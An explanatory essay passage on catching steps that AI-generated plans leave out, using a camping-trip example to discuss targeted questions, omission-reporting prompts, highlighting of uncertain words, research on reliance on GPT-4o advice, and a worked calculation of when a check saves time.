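Specific questions seem more promising. In the holiday experiment by Mantel and colleagues, students were less keen on the trip if they had first rated four features that the advertisement left out. Asking a camper "How will everyone get there?" should likewise help more than asking "Is anything missing?" But whoever writes the questions has to think of transport first. A chatbot could ask about the user's circumstances before it writes a plan, though one traveller had to tell ChatGPT to do so.

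A direct instruction helps AI checkers a little. Fox and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they told the model to report omissions. With the instruction, the model flagged 25.6% of the notes that had an omission, up from 13.1%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%.

### Why marking doubtful words doesn't help

Highlighting the words a model was unsure about, as in the car-buying experiment, can't reveal a step that the model never wrote. Software could calculate how likely the model was to write "arrange transport" somewhere in the plan, but only after someone had suggested transport as a possible missing step.

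In *AbsenceBench*, models were much better at identifying removed text when placeholders marked where it had been. The researchers knew where to put the placeholders because they had removed the text themselves. To add placeholders to a camping plan, a tool would first have to find where steps were missing, which is most of the problem.

Highlighting doesn't always work well for wrong answers either. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o on logic questions and on estimating the number of beans in a jar. Some saw the plain advice. Others saw it with a warning to check it or with uncertain words highlighted, or got guidance instead of a direct answer. Of these three changes, highlighting affected reliance the least, and it made people's impressions of the advice worse.

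The changes generally reduced reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the warning made people better at telling when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions. Everyone answered each question before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

Following less of the plan wouldn't help with missing steps either, since a camper who drops two useful steps still hasn't arranged transport.

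### When is a check worth the time?

Checking takes effort, and more checking isn't necessarily better. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who got guidance without a direct answer took significantly longer. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear difference in overall mental effort between their groups, but people found answering both questions more demanding than the assumptions question alone. They also rated the pair as more helpful, although it didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

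A rough calculation shows when a check is worthwhile:

time saved = (chance of a gap × chance of finding it × time the gap would cost) − (chance of no gap × chance of a false alarm × time to dismiss it)

Suppose that one camping plan in ten lacks something that would cost three hours, and that dismissing a false alarm takes two minutes. (These numbers are invented.) If a check worked as well as the single-prompt method did on medical notes, it would save about six and a half minutes per plan on average:

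(0.1 × 0.369 × 180) − (0.9 × 0.062 × 2) ≈ 6.5 minutes

Asking a chatbot for a second list and skimming it might take less time than the person would lose to the missing step, but an hour of careful review would not be worth it. If the missing step would waste only two minutes, as when a host forgets to choose music, checking would save almost no time.
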